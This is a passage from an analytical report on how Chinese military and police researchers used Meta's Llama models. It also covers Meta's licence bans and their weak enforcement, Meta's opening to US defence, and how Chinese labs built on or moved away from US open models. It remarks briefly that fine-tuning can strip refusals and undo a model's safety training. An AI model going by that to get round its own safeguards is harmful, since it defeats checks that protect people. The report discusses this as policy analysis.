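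Under this proposal, Llama would extract the important facts from reports, write incident summaries and sort events into categories, leaving officers more time for emergencies. Given a rambling account of a stolen scooter, for example, the model might return the place, the time, a description of the thief and the label "theft". Cheung also mentions feeding such a system social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records, and using it to predict where police should respond first. Such prediction is much harder than summarising, and a model that condenses reports accurately may still be unable to predict where the next crime will happen.

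Cheung describes these models as "deployed" in a section heading, but writes below it that the techniques are "currently being studied" in Yueqing, and gives no accuracy figure. The police could easily test the sorting by running old reports through the model and comparing its labels with the ones officers chose. They would have to check urgent cases separately, because if one report in a hundred is urgent, a model that labels everything routine is right 99% of the time but misses every urgent case.

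Cheung cites the Yueqing article for ways to run models on less powerful computers. One is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A 13B model shrinks from 26 gigabytes to 6.5 when its weights are stored in 4 bits instead of 16, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card, which a local police force could afford.

### What the Chinese authors found wrong with Llama

The most obvious problem was the shortage of Chinese training data. By Meta's count, Llama 2's training text was 0.13% Chinese and almost 90% English. The first two Llama generations also shared a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, and a Chinese character missing from it is split into up to three tokens. A Chinese report therefore takes more computation to process and fills more of the model's limited context window. Cheung cites *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024) for this complaint. The team, from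 the engineering university of China's paramilitary police, developed a military command system called Aiwu. They compared candidate models and claimed that Aiwu was better at understanding military language on specific tasks.

Llama also had too little military knowledge, because Meta had trained it on general material. Training it on military documents would help, but the most useful ones are secret. According to Recorded Future, a November 2023 article by AMS researchers listed the difficulty of training on state secrets among the obstacles to using generative AI. Even if the army trains a downloaded model on its own computers, the model may reveal secrets to anyone who can query it, so the army has to guard it as closely as the documents.

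Some researchers may have accepted that risk. The Decoder reports that the Chengdu team trained its model on classified combat logs, weapons inventories and instruction manuals. Cheung makes a similar claim about classified documents but cites Xu's policing article, an odd source for a claim about military data.

Hallucination was the researchers' main concern, and it remains a concern with newer models. In June 2026 engineers at the Chengdu institute warned that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar parameters wrong, according to MiGFlug's *The J-36’s Designers Have a Warning About AI*. A wrong radar parameter would ruin a jamming plan. Researchers at the AMS had warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control.

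One partial remedy is to retrieve relevant information for the model. In *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, Chinese researchers fine-tuned a small general model to pick out names and other specific items in text, and used software to supply it with relevant expert knowledge while it worked. They reported an effective system at little cost. Two writers in the PLA's official newspaper pointed out another weakness in August 2024, which is that a model can draw only on its training data and so still depends on fresh intelligence. Retrieval helps with this too, but not if the retrieved document is wrong.

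### How much papers, patents and sales claims prove

Recorded Future did not try to verify the technical claims it collected. Its warning that developers may exaggerate applies to the AVIC study, because the same researchers designed the system, the simulator's scoring and presumably the comparison.

Some papers contain no test. *Analysis of typical applications and key technologies of large model driven jamming* (2024) proposes using large models at each stage of electronic warfare, from sensing signals to judging whether the jamming worked, but its abstract mentions no experiment. Outsiders also can't easily check such plans against official policy. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) notes that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentized" warfare, although Chinese strategists and academics had published thousands of articles and commentaries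 that show how they think.

A model's name in a patent application doesn't prove that anyone used the model. In September 2024 the AMS Systems Engineering Institute applied to patent a way of summarising open-source intelligence. Recorded Future found that the application refers to Llama and Llama 2, but also to Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which Google DeepMind never released. The institute can't have run those three, so it must have named at least some of the models only as background.

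NUDT's October 2024 application is better evidence because it refers repeatedly to two specific models, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B, which Meta trained further on computer code. In its example, a user asks about a reconnaissance target, and the system identifies the survey data and satellite images it needs, prepares them and analyses the target area. Neither Llama model can process images, so Llama probably chooses which programs to run and in what order, while other software examines the images. This is a real use for a small model, but a much more modest one than analysing satellite images.

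Recorded Future found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. Only three were likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work, and another fifteen were plausible but unconfirmed. Recorded Future does not mention Llama in its descriptions of those three.

DataExa, a Chinese company whose customers include PLA theatre commands, advertises a "military large model" called Tianji with more than 70 uses. In October 2023 it announced that the platform behind Tianji included Llama, ChatGLM and BLOOM. A month later, its promotional video showed the intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, so DataExa's customers may never have used Llama. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that another firm, Jing'an, claimed on social media to have locked onto more than 100 US warships in a few days. US officials and former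 analysts doubted that Chinese firms can penetrate American stealth communications, though one official was worried by the intent.

Civilian researchers in China were still experimenting with models descended from Llama in 2025 and 2026. In *Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models Against Jamming Attacks* (2025), a team at Xiamen University ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on a test system of unmanned vehicles under jamming. American academics built LLaVA, which handles images as well as text, on Vicuna, a model derived from Llama. A reinforcement-learning program protected the language model's radio link by choosing the channel, the transmission power and how much to compress the model. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), also at Xiamen, simulated communications at sea with LLaVA and other models, and reported 13.6% better perception accuracy and 66.2% lower energy use than a rival scheme. Both teams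 used a model from 2023, which suggests that convenience mattered more to them than having the latest American release.

Secrecy makes the public record understate Chinese military work with Llama, whereas salesmanship exaggerates it. Military reviewers are unlikely to let researchers publish details of a working jammer or name the radars it defeats, so the public papers may over-represent early and unimportant projects. Since Meta cannot track downloaded copies, a PLA unit could have used a Llama-based tool every day since 2023 without anyone outside China knowing.

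## Meta's licence terms and its response to the reports

Meta forbade military use of Llama from the first release, but changed the wording in July 2023. Most press accounts of ChatBIT quote a clause that did not apply to the model ChatBIT's developers used.

### What Meta forbade

Researchers who wanted the first LLaMA had to accept Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which permits only non-commercial research. It bars any use for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology", for surveillance or surveillance research, and for biometric processing. The ban extends to derivative works and any data the software produces, so it covers a fine-tuned model such as ChatBIT and would also cover a model distilled from LLaMA's answers. The agreement doesn't mention espionage. Another clause excludes anyone on a US government list of restricted parties and forbids users from disguising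 their location.

With Llama 2, Meta moved its list of forbidden uses into a separate document. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything covered by the State Department's arms-export rules. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the 2025 models, has the same clause. The policy binds users because Meta makes it part of the licence. The Llama 3.2 agreement, for example, does this and also requires users to obey trade laws.

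The Llama 2 terms are longer than the first licence but weaker in two respects. Their military clause comes under a heading about activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", a condition absent from the first licence. A Chinese institute could argue that a chatbot summarising news reports is permitted because it endangers nobody. Meta would answer that the policy lists military use as an example of a dangerous activity, so no further proof of danger is necessary. The terms also no longer list surveillance as a forbidden use. They forbid processing sensitive personal information without legally required consent, but Chinese law gives the police wide powers. The Yueqing proposal to feed surveillance transcripts to Llama would therefore have broken the first licence but perhaps not the second.

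Zhang and colleagues built ChatBIT on the first LLaMA, so the original agreement governed it. They described their model as a tool for military intelligence, which plainly breached the agreement's ban on military purposes. Pomfret and Pang mistakenly quoted the espionage clause from the later policy, but the error doesn't change the conclusion about ChatBIT. The later policy did apply to the AVIC and NORINCO researchers, who used Llama 2, and jamming an enemy's radar clearly falls under its ban on warfare.

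### How the ban works and where it fails

Meta claims copyright in the model and lets people copy it as long as they keep to the licence terms. Under the first agreement, a user who breaks the terms loses this permission automatically, and any further copying infringes Meta's rights. However, lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights, because a computer sets them rather than a person. If it doesn't, Meta has to rely on the contract alone.

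A contract binds only those who agree to it. People who applied to Meta for LLaMA clicked a button to accept the terms, a step that people who took a leaked copy skipped. Under the agreement, using the model also counts as acceptance, though a court might hesitate to hold people to terms they had never seen. Zhang's group could have obtained the weights from Meta or from the leak. If Meta approved one of the university researchers, that permission was personal, and the researcher had no right to share the model with the two co-authors from the Academy of Military Science.

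Meta has to discover a breach of its licence before it can act on it. People had downloaded its models more than 350 million times by August 2024, according to the Deccan Herald. Meta asks for contact information before a user can download Llama 2 from Hugging Face, but the user can give a false name or get the file from a friend. Foreign readers learned of ChatBIT only because its developers named LLaMA-13B in a public abstract, and the news still took about five months to reach them. Meta might never have known if the developers had written "an open-source model" instead.

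If Meta sued, the first agreement would send the dispute to the courts of San Mateo County, California, where Meta has its headquarters. The Llama 2 licence also requires a California court. A user in breach must pay Meta's reasonable legal fees. But a PLA institute is unlikely to own anything in California that a court could seize. US law shields foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits, and China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing each other's judgments. Meta would also struggle to prove a large loss, because it gave the model away.

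A victory in court would not stop ChatBIT from running either, because ending a licence changes the user's legal position but not their copy of the model.

Developers sometimes enforce their terms by training a model to refuse forbidden requests. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that the risks Meta tried to reduce in Llama 2 through human feedback corresponded closely to its acceptable use policy. Meta named crime, hateful or harmful activities and unqualified advice as the main categories, and its examples included terrorism and medical advice but not ordinary military work. The model would probably have summarised an enemy's exercises for a staff officer who asked. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, and anyone adapting a model for an army will be fine-tuning it anyway.

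### Who has reason to obey

Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" because nobody can hold the PLA to them, and faults Meta for releasing technology on trust. A July commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also called Llama 3's military ban a challenge to enforce. This criticism is hard to dispute in the PLA's case. Two of its researchers put their names to a paper in a military university's journal about a use the licence forbids, evidently without fearing the consequences. William Hannas, the lead analyst at CSET, told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar", but he attributed this to the amount of collaboration between Chinese and American scientists, not to a defect in Meta's licence.

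The terms are more likely to restrain Chinese companies with business or investors abroad. Meta can sue such a company wherever it has a subsidiary, a bank account or customers, and foreign investors will want to know whether its products infringe anyone's rights. These companies also have lawyers who read licences. One Llama term, which seems to have been written for the largest companies, requires any company whose services have more than 700 million users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Tencent, whose messaging app WeChat has more than a billion users, could hardly build Llama into the app without Meta finding out. Such a company would also take a risk by selling a Llama-based system to the PLA, and could avoid that risk by using a Chinese model.

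That argument rests on incentives, not on a known example of a company that held back, and AVIC is an exception to it. AVIC bought the American aircraft maker Cirrus through a subsidiary in 2011, so it had valuable property within reach of a US court, but its researchers still published their Llama 2 jamming study. They may never have thought about the licence, as engineers writing a research paper often don't. The terms probably do more to discourage commercial products, which lawyers review and customers can inspect, than experiments by state employees.

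### Meta's answer and the opening to US defence

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang of Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson also told Reuters that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant, according to the version of the statement in Meyer (2024), *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*. The spokesperson said China was already investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology, and that Chinese companies were publishing open models as fast as American companies or faster. In the copy printed by Pakistan Today, Meta added that the United States must embrace open innovation.

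Both of Meta's answers can be true, but the second makes the first less important. If Chinese models were good enough to make Llama irrelevant, a ban on using Llama would protect nobody, however well Meta enforced it. It was fair for Meta to call the model "outdated" but not "single", because the same Reuters story reported AVIC's work with Llama 2.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the story, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). The Deccan Herald described the move as an exception to the acceptable use policy, and a Meta spokesperson said it would also cover Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance.

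The timing makes the announcement look like damage control, but Meta had begun the work earlier. On 30 October Mark Zuckerberg opened Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) with remarks that included a plan to get Llama adopted "across the US government", as reported by Heath (2024), in *Meta is pushing for the government to use its AI*. That alone proves little, because Reuters may already have sent Meta its questions. Clegg's post is better evidence. It describes projects already under way:

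- Lockheed Martin had built Llama into its internal AI system, where staff used it to write code and analyse data.
- Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster.
- Scale AI was fine-tuning it for national security teams, for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses.

Some American contractors had evidently been adapting Llama for defence work before Meta told the public about the exception to its ban. Companies can't start and finish that much work in a weekend, and Meyer also thought it unlikely that Meta had assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days.

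Meta had already made Clegg's main argument by March 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024) reported that month that Meta had warned NTIA that if Washington restricted open models, technology from other countries could "become the global norm". Clegg's November post repeats the warning, names China as the rival and does not mention ChatBIT. The Reuters story probably made Meta more anxious to win the argument. Two people with knowledge of the company told the Deccan Herald's reporter that executives already feared harsh regulation of open models and that the story had heightened those fears.

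Meta widened the exception the following year. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Joel Kaplan (2025), Clegg's successor, confirmed that the Five Eyes partners had had access since late 2024 and said Meta was extending it to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Meta would consider more countries in consultation with the US government. Kaplan recommended Llama because governments can keep their data in-house and fine-tune the model on their own secrets. Both features are just as useful to the PLA. Meta can give allied governments legal permission and technical help that it denies to China, but the weights are the same for everyone.

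### Reaction in Congress

After the Reuters story, Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote on X that Chinese military use of Llama showed the need for export controls on AI through a bill called the ENFORCE Act, according to Meyer. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party posted that it had taken note of the story. Pentagon spokesman John Supple told Pomfret and Pang that open models had both benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring what competitors could do. LLaMA-13B had already been circulating for twenty months and no new law could retrieve it, so McCaul's proposal could affect only later models.

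Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified on 9 April 2025 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who had written to Zuckerberg about the 2023 leak. She said the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies from 2015, when it was trying to enter the Chinese market, and linked those briefings directly to Chinese military use of Llama. She also said Llama had contributed to DeepSeek's success. Meta said the testimony was false and that it does not operate its services in China.

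Wynn-Williams left Facebook in 2017, six years before the first LLaMA, so she could speak from experience about the company's dealings with Beijing but not about the model. The alleged briefings aren't needed to explain ChatBIT, since the leak had made LLaMA available to anyone in China. Her testimony matters more for judging how far senators should trust Meta when it presents itself as a defender of American interests.

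### What Meta has published since 2025

Meta no longer publishes the weights of its strongest model, as it did in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. In April 2026 it launched a new family of models called Muse. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark, unlike Meta's earlier models, was released without its weights and was mainly available inside Meta's own products. Four months later Meta began publishing weights again, but not those of its best model.

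| Model | Date | Weights and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Withheld at launch |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | 10 August 2026 | Published under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | 15 October 2026 | Published under Meta's own Muse Model License |
| Muse Wonder | Shortly before Muse Spark Open | Withheld |

Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's developer site lists *Muse Spark 1.3*, so the open version is not the latest. Muse Wonder, which Meta presents as a frontier model, sits above both. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta has released no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders cannot measure how much Meta is holding back.

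Meta executive Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology. The security concern is easy to understand because Meta cannot recall a dangerous model once it is published, but the performance reason is less obvious, and Kitson does not explain it. Wang's position is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if Meta's competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

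Zuckerberg made the case for releasing AI models openly in an August 2026 essay. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) summarises his main argument, that people will be worse off if a few companies or governments control advanced AI. He also defended distillation on the grounds that "you can learn from anything you can observe", although the Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he asked Washington to lower the barriers to open models so that American ones can compete with Chinese ones. Meta also has a commercial motive. Fortune pointed out that Llama had given the company influence over how others build AI, even though its rivals earned more by selling access.

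The new terms are looser for the small model than for the large one. The small model, Muse Glimmer, is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not ban military use, though Baseten, which hosts models for developers, also mentions a usage policy for it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" for the larger model that let many developers use it for free, and does not mention military use. Meta gave the larger model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and judged that the model met the company's own thresholds for release. The announcement also directs developers to software for training the model further, which could be used to undo the safety training.

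Muse Spark Open needs far more memory than LLaMA-13B, but it can run without a data centre. At 16 bits each, its 816 billion parameters would take up 1,632 gigabytes. Meta runs it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, so it must be storing the parameters at lower precision. At 8 bits, they take up 816 gigabytes and fit in the two machines' combined memory. The model uses only 42 billion parameters for each token, which keeps it reasonably fast on such machines. Any military institute that could afford the graphics cards for ChatBIT could probably afford two of these desktops.

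Kitson reports that Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and regards the adoption of its core principles abroad as a good result. Wang also wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States, and Chinese programmers building on an American model would help with that. But Meta has no reliable way to tell whether a download comes from a start-up in Hangzhou or an institute of the Academy of Military Science.

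## How Chinese labs and developers have built on US open models

By April 2023, weeks after LLaMA leaked, Chinese researchers had published a version that could write good Chinese. Many other Chinese models followed, and press reports have described some of them as "built on Llama". The phrase can refer to four kinds of reuse, which save very different amounts of work.

| Kind of reuse | What the developer takes | What the developer still has to do |
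|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a US model | Trained weights | Train them further on new examples |
| Copying its architecture | The design, and often the code | Gather the data and train every weight |
| Using it as the student in distillation | Trained weights | Produce answers with a stronger model and train on them |
| Using US data and tools | Training text and software | Design the model and train every weight |

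### Teaching LLaMA Chinese

In *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) first expanded LLaMA's vocabulary, which covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. They compiled 20,000 Chinese tokens and merged them with Meta's 32,000. About 2,000 tokens were on both lists, so the new vocabulary had 49,953. This cut a sample sentence of 28 characters from 35 tokens to 16. The model could therefore fit about twice as much Chinese into its context window and write it about twice as fast.

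The added tokens had no learned meaning yet, so the team continued Meta's original training on Chinese text, using 20 gigabytes for the basic models and 120 for the ones it labelled "Plus". It used LoRA, mostly with a rank of 8, on up to 48 Nvidia A40 GPUs. It then fine-tuned these models on two to four million instructions with answers, which turned them into chatbots called Chinese Alpaca. Some of the answers came from ChatGPT and some from Stanford's Alpaca, so the team used American data as well as American weights.

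By starting from Llama, the team avoided nearly all of the training. A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, so 120 gigabytes holds about 40 billion characters, or 23 billion tokens at the sample sentence's ratio of characters to tokens. The instructions add at most another 2.2 billion, because the team cut each example off at 512 tokens. The total is about 2.5% of the trillion tokens Meta had used to train the 13B model.

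The resulting chatbot was better at Chinese but still weak. On C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese where guessing earns 25%, the original LLaMA-13B scored 29.6% after seeing five worked examples. Training on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text raised this to 33.7%, and the Plus version, trained on six times as much text, scored 33.3%. The Plus chatbot reached 39.9%, compared with 54.4% for ChatGPT. Small differences on this exam mean little, since Cui and colleagues raised the score of one of their own chatbots from 30.9% to 36.7% just by changing how they ran the test.

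A second test gives a better idea of which abilities came from Meta's LLaMA. The team put 200 questions to three of its chatbots, and people checked the grades GPT-4 gave the answers. The 33B chatbot was trained on only 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, but it scored 84.5 out of 100 on numerical reasoning, compared with 61.5 for the 13B Plus chatbot. Only the 33B model correctly answered a question about whether a kilogram of cotton or a kilogram of iron is heavier, though the smaller model wrote better letters. The researchers suggest that reasoning and coding depend less on language and that the larger chatbot inherited these abilities from LLaMA. This is plausible, and would mean that inexpensive adaptation mostly improves fluency, while the harder skills depend on the base model.

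Llama had alternatives even in 2023. ChatGLM-6B, which Chinese developers had trained from scratch, scored 38.9% on C-Eval without worked examples. The 13B Plus chatbot, with more than twice as many parameters, scored 41.5%.

### Yi and the argument over its name

A model's architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how large its matrices are and in what order the computer applies them. A developer can copy the architecture without copying any of the weights.

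01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, released its 6B and 34B Yi models in November 2023. In *Yi* (2024), the company states that its code is based on Meta's implementation of LLaMA and lists the changes. For example, it gave both models a memory-saving form of attention that Meta had used only in the largest Llama 2, and it adjusted how they track word order so that they could handle much longer texts. 01.AI then trained both models from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese.

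The dispute began that month, when the developer Eric Hartford pointed out on Hugging Face that Yi's files followed Llama's layout except for the names of two components. Hartford wanted the original names back so that software written for Llama would run Yi without changes. 01.AI called the renaming an oversight and agreed to restore them. To people who didn't know the difference between an architecture and weights, the renaming looked like an attempt to disguise a copy of Meta's model.

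Anyone could check that Yi-34B was not a copy of a Llama model, because Meta's matrices would not have fitted it. The lists of numbers that pass between Yi-34B's layers are 7,168 long, whereas those in the Llama models of the time were 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 or 8,192 long. Llama's design was itself partly based on other companies' work. Google researchers published its foundation, the Transformer, in 2017, and several laboratories, including OpenAI and DeepMind, refined it before Meta did.

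01.AI borrowed Llama's design for its Yi models but still had to do all of the training itself. Training Yi-34B took about a sixth more computation than training the largest model in the first LLaMA family, as measured roughly by multiplying each model's parameters by its training tokens. The borrowed design reduced 01.AI's risk, because Meta had already shown that it worked at 65 billion parameters, and it made Yi compatible with a lot of free software. But the company still ran extensive experiments with the architecture, and it credits the quality of its data for Yi's performance. A reasonable guess is that copying the design saved its engineers a few weeks or months.

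Programs that load models need to know the architecture, so developers label a model "Llama" if it has Llama's structure, wherever its weights came from. *ABLE* (2026), a study that maps relationships between language models, lists two Chinese models under the type "Llama": TigerBot-13B, whose developers started from Meta's weights, and SUS-Chat-34B, which a university in Shenzhen fine-tuned from Yi. A journalist or congressional aide who searched for that label would wrongly count SUS-Chat-34B as a descendant of Meta's model.

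*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, counted a model as derived from another only if it inherited the other's weights, so sharing an architecture or code was not enough. TigerBot-13B counts as a descendant of Llama under this test, and SUS-Chat as a descendant of Yi.

### DeepSeek's distilled Llama

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a version of Llama that it had improved using its own R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built R1 from its own DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. It then assembled about 800,000 examples for training other models. About 600,000 were worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, after DeepSeek had removed the wrong ones. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.

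DeepSeek fine-tuned six models smaller than its own R1, four from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. The largest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) gives scores for both the original Llama model and DeepSeek's fine-tuned version.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | After DeepSeek's training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 25.8 | 70.0 |
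| AIME 2025, the following year's paper | 6.7 | 55.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, postgraduate science | 50.5 | 65.2 |
| MATH-500, varied mathematics problems | 73.8 | 94.5 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 92.1 | 85.1 |
| Arena Hard, general conversation | 72.9 | 65.4 |

The gains in mathematics are too large to be due to chance, even though each AIME exam has only 30 questions. The 2025 results are the better evidence, because that exam's questions are less likely to have been in training data. But the model became worse at following instructions and at conversation. An analyst who wanted a report in a fixed format might have done better with Meta's original model.

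By starting from Llama, DeepSeek avoided more than 99.9% of the training, measured in tokens. Its examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. Meta had used more than 15 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Meta's training took 7 million GPU-hours, according to its model card, as repeated on the page *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*. Scaling that down by the number of tokens suggests that DeepSeek needed roughly 4,000 to 6,000 GPU-hours to train Llama on the examples, plus 5,000 to create them.

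Although Llama saved DeepSeek an enormous amount of work, DeepSeek had an almost equally good alternative in Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model from Alibaba less than half the size. DeepSeek trained it on the same examples, and it scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, 62.1 on GPQA Diamond and 94.3 on MATH-500. The Chinese-LLaMA team had fewer alternatives in early 2023, so Llama probably mattered more to that team, even though it saved a slightly smaller share of the work.

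The distilled Llama is also poor evidence for Sarah Wynn-Williams's claim to the Senate that Llama contributed to DeepSeek's success, because in this project the reasoning ability passed from a Chinese model to an American one. R1's weights did not come from Meta, though Llama may have helped DeepSeek in other ways, such as by giving its engineers a published design to study.

The licensing of DeepSeek's distilled Llama models is easy to misread. On the 70B model's download page, DeepSeek lists only the MIT licence, which allows any use, including military use. For the 8B version, NVIDIA also lists Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, with the notice "Built with Llama". A PLA institute that adapted either model would probably still be breaking Meta's terms, though it might not know it.

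### American data and tools

Reuse of data and software attracts the least attention, but it is nearly universal. 01.AI took web pages for Yi from Common Crawl, an archive run by an American non-profit. It used Megatron and DeepSpeed, free programs from Nvidia and Microsoft, to fine-tune the model across many GPUs. Cui and colleagues also used DeepSpeed. Using these programs spared both teams from writing a lot of difficult software, though it gave them no trained weights.

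Nvidia now publishes training data on a large scale. It released 173 billion tokens of code, collected from GitHub up to September 2025, with the 550-billion-parameter model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The release also included datasets for law, factual recall and reasoning. Developers can use data like this to give their own models a skill without using Nvidia's weights. When Nvidia added the legal dataset to the training of a smaller model, that model's average score on a group of legal tests rose from 64.6 to 74.7.

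European developers provide the clearest examples of how much others rely on this data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists a training mix that took 13.7% of its tokens from a single Nvidia collection of web text, and more than a quarter from Nvidia once its code collections are included. The developers still paid for all of the training, but they did not have to filter those web pages or spend GPU time generating the synthetic examples.

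Chinese laboratories can download the same training text from Nvidia, but unless a laboratory discloses what it trained on, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it used that text. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's weights, which anyone can compare, but training text leaves no such clear trace.

Some of this American data was itself generated with Chinese models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Italian model trained on an Nvidia dataset that includes questions and answers Nvidia generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. The paper warns that anyone who distributes a model trained on this dataset has to follow terms from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. A Chinese company using the dataset would be training on the output of other Chinese companies' models.

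### From Llama to Qwen

Hugging Face provides the best public record of which models developers build on. Someone who uploads an adapted model can add a tag naming the model it started from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted these tags for about 1,500 important base models. It excluded adapted models with five or fewer downloads and copies that only repackage a model to run on home computers.

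By one count, Llama's share of new derivative models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. All Chinese models accounted for 70% that month, so developers who adapted a Chinese model almost always chose Qwen. DeepSeek's models are better known, but its main ones are far too large for most people to fine-tune. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, including several that fit on a single graphics card.

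Qwen overtook Llama in new derivatives before it did in downloads. Lambert and Brand date the crossover in downloads to September 2025, when each family had about 325 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million and Llama had 476 million. They date Qwen's lead in derivatives to June 2024, but they also attribute that month's spike mostly to spam, and Llama peaked two months later. May 2025 is a safer date, because Qwen consistently had 40% or more of new derivatives from then on.

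Other published figures give running totals rather than monthly shares. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March study from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, and by August Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) put the number above 200,000. Usage figures also vary. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models produced 72.7% of the text from leading open models in January 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Takshashila Institution cites a share of nearly 30% in late 2025, apparently lower because it also counts closed models.

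The derivative count depends on uploaders filling in the tag, and it treats a student's weekend experiment the same as a commercial product. If someone fine-tunes DeepSeek's distilled Llama and names it as the parent, the result may count as Chinese, even though Meta did most of the training. The count also groups models by where the base model came from, so it doesn't show where users live. Many developers in China download from ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform, which Lambert and Brand did not track. Their figures show that developers worldwide moved from Llama to Qwen. They can't confirm the same for China, but Chinese developers probably moved at least as decisively because Qwen is better in Chinese.

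### American products with Chinese weights

The best-documented American product built this way is Composer 2, a coding model that the San Francisco company Cursor released in March 2026. After users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from Moonshot AI in Beijing, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), saying that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

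Cursor did much more of its own training than the Chinese-LLaMA team had. Its engineers continued Kimi's general training and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had, whereas Cui and colleagues had added about a fortieth to Meta's training.

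Composer 2.5 followed in May and started from the same Kimi model. According to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total computing this time. The education company DeepLearning.AI judged in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on coding for a fraction of the price. Cursor, an American company, had enough money and data for all that training but still chose to start from a Chinese model, presumably because no American company had published an equally good one.

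Others use Chinese models partly because of their price. The newsletter Memorandum quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, telling Bloomberg that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen because it is "fast and cheap". Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* also cites price to explain the wider use of Chinese models, estimating that they offer about 90% of the capability of American ones at much lower cost.

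Nvidia also trained its Llama-Nemotron models, which start from Meta's weights, partly on answers from R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. It then used reinforcement learning to raise the largest one's scores above R1's on several tests.

### Who in China still uses American models

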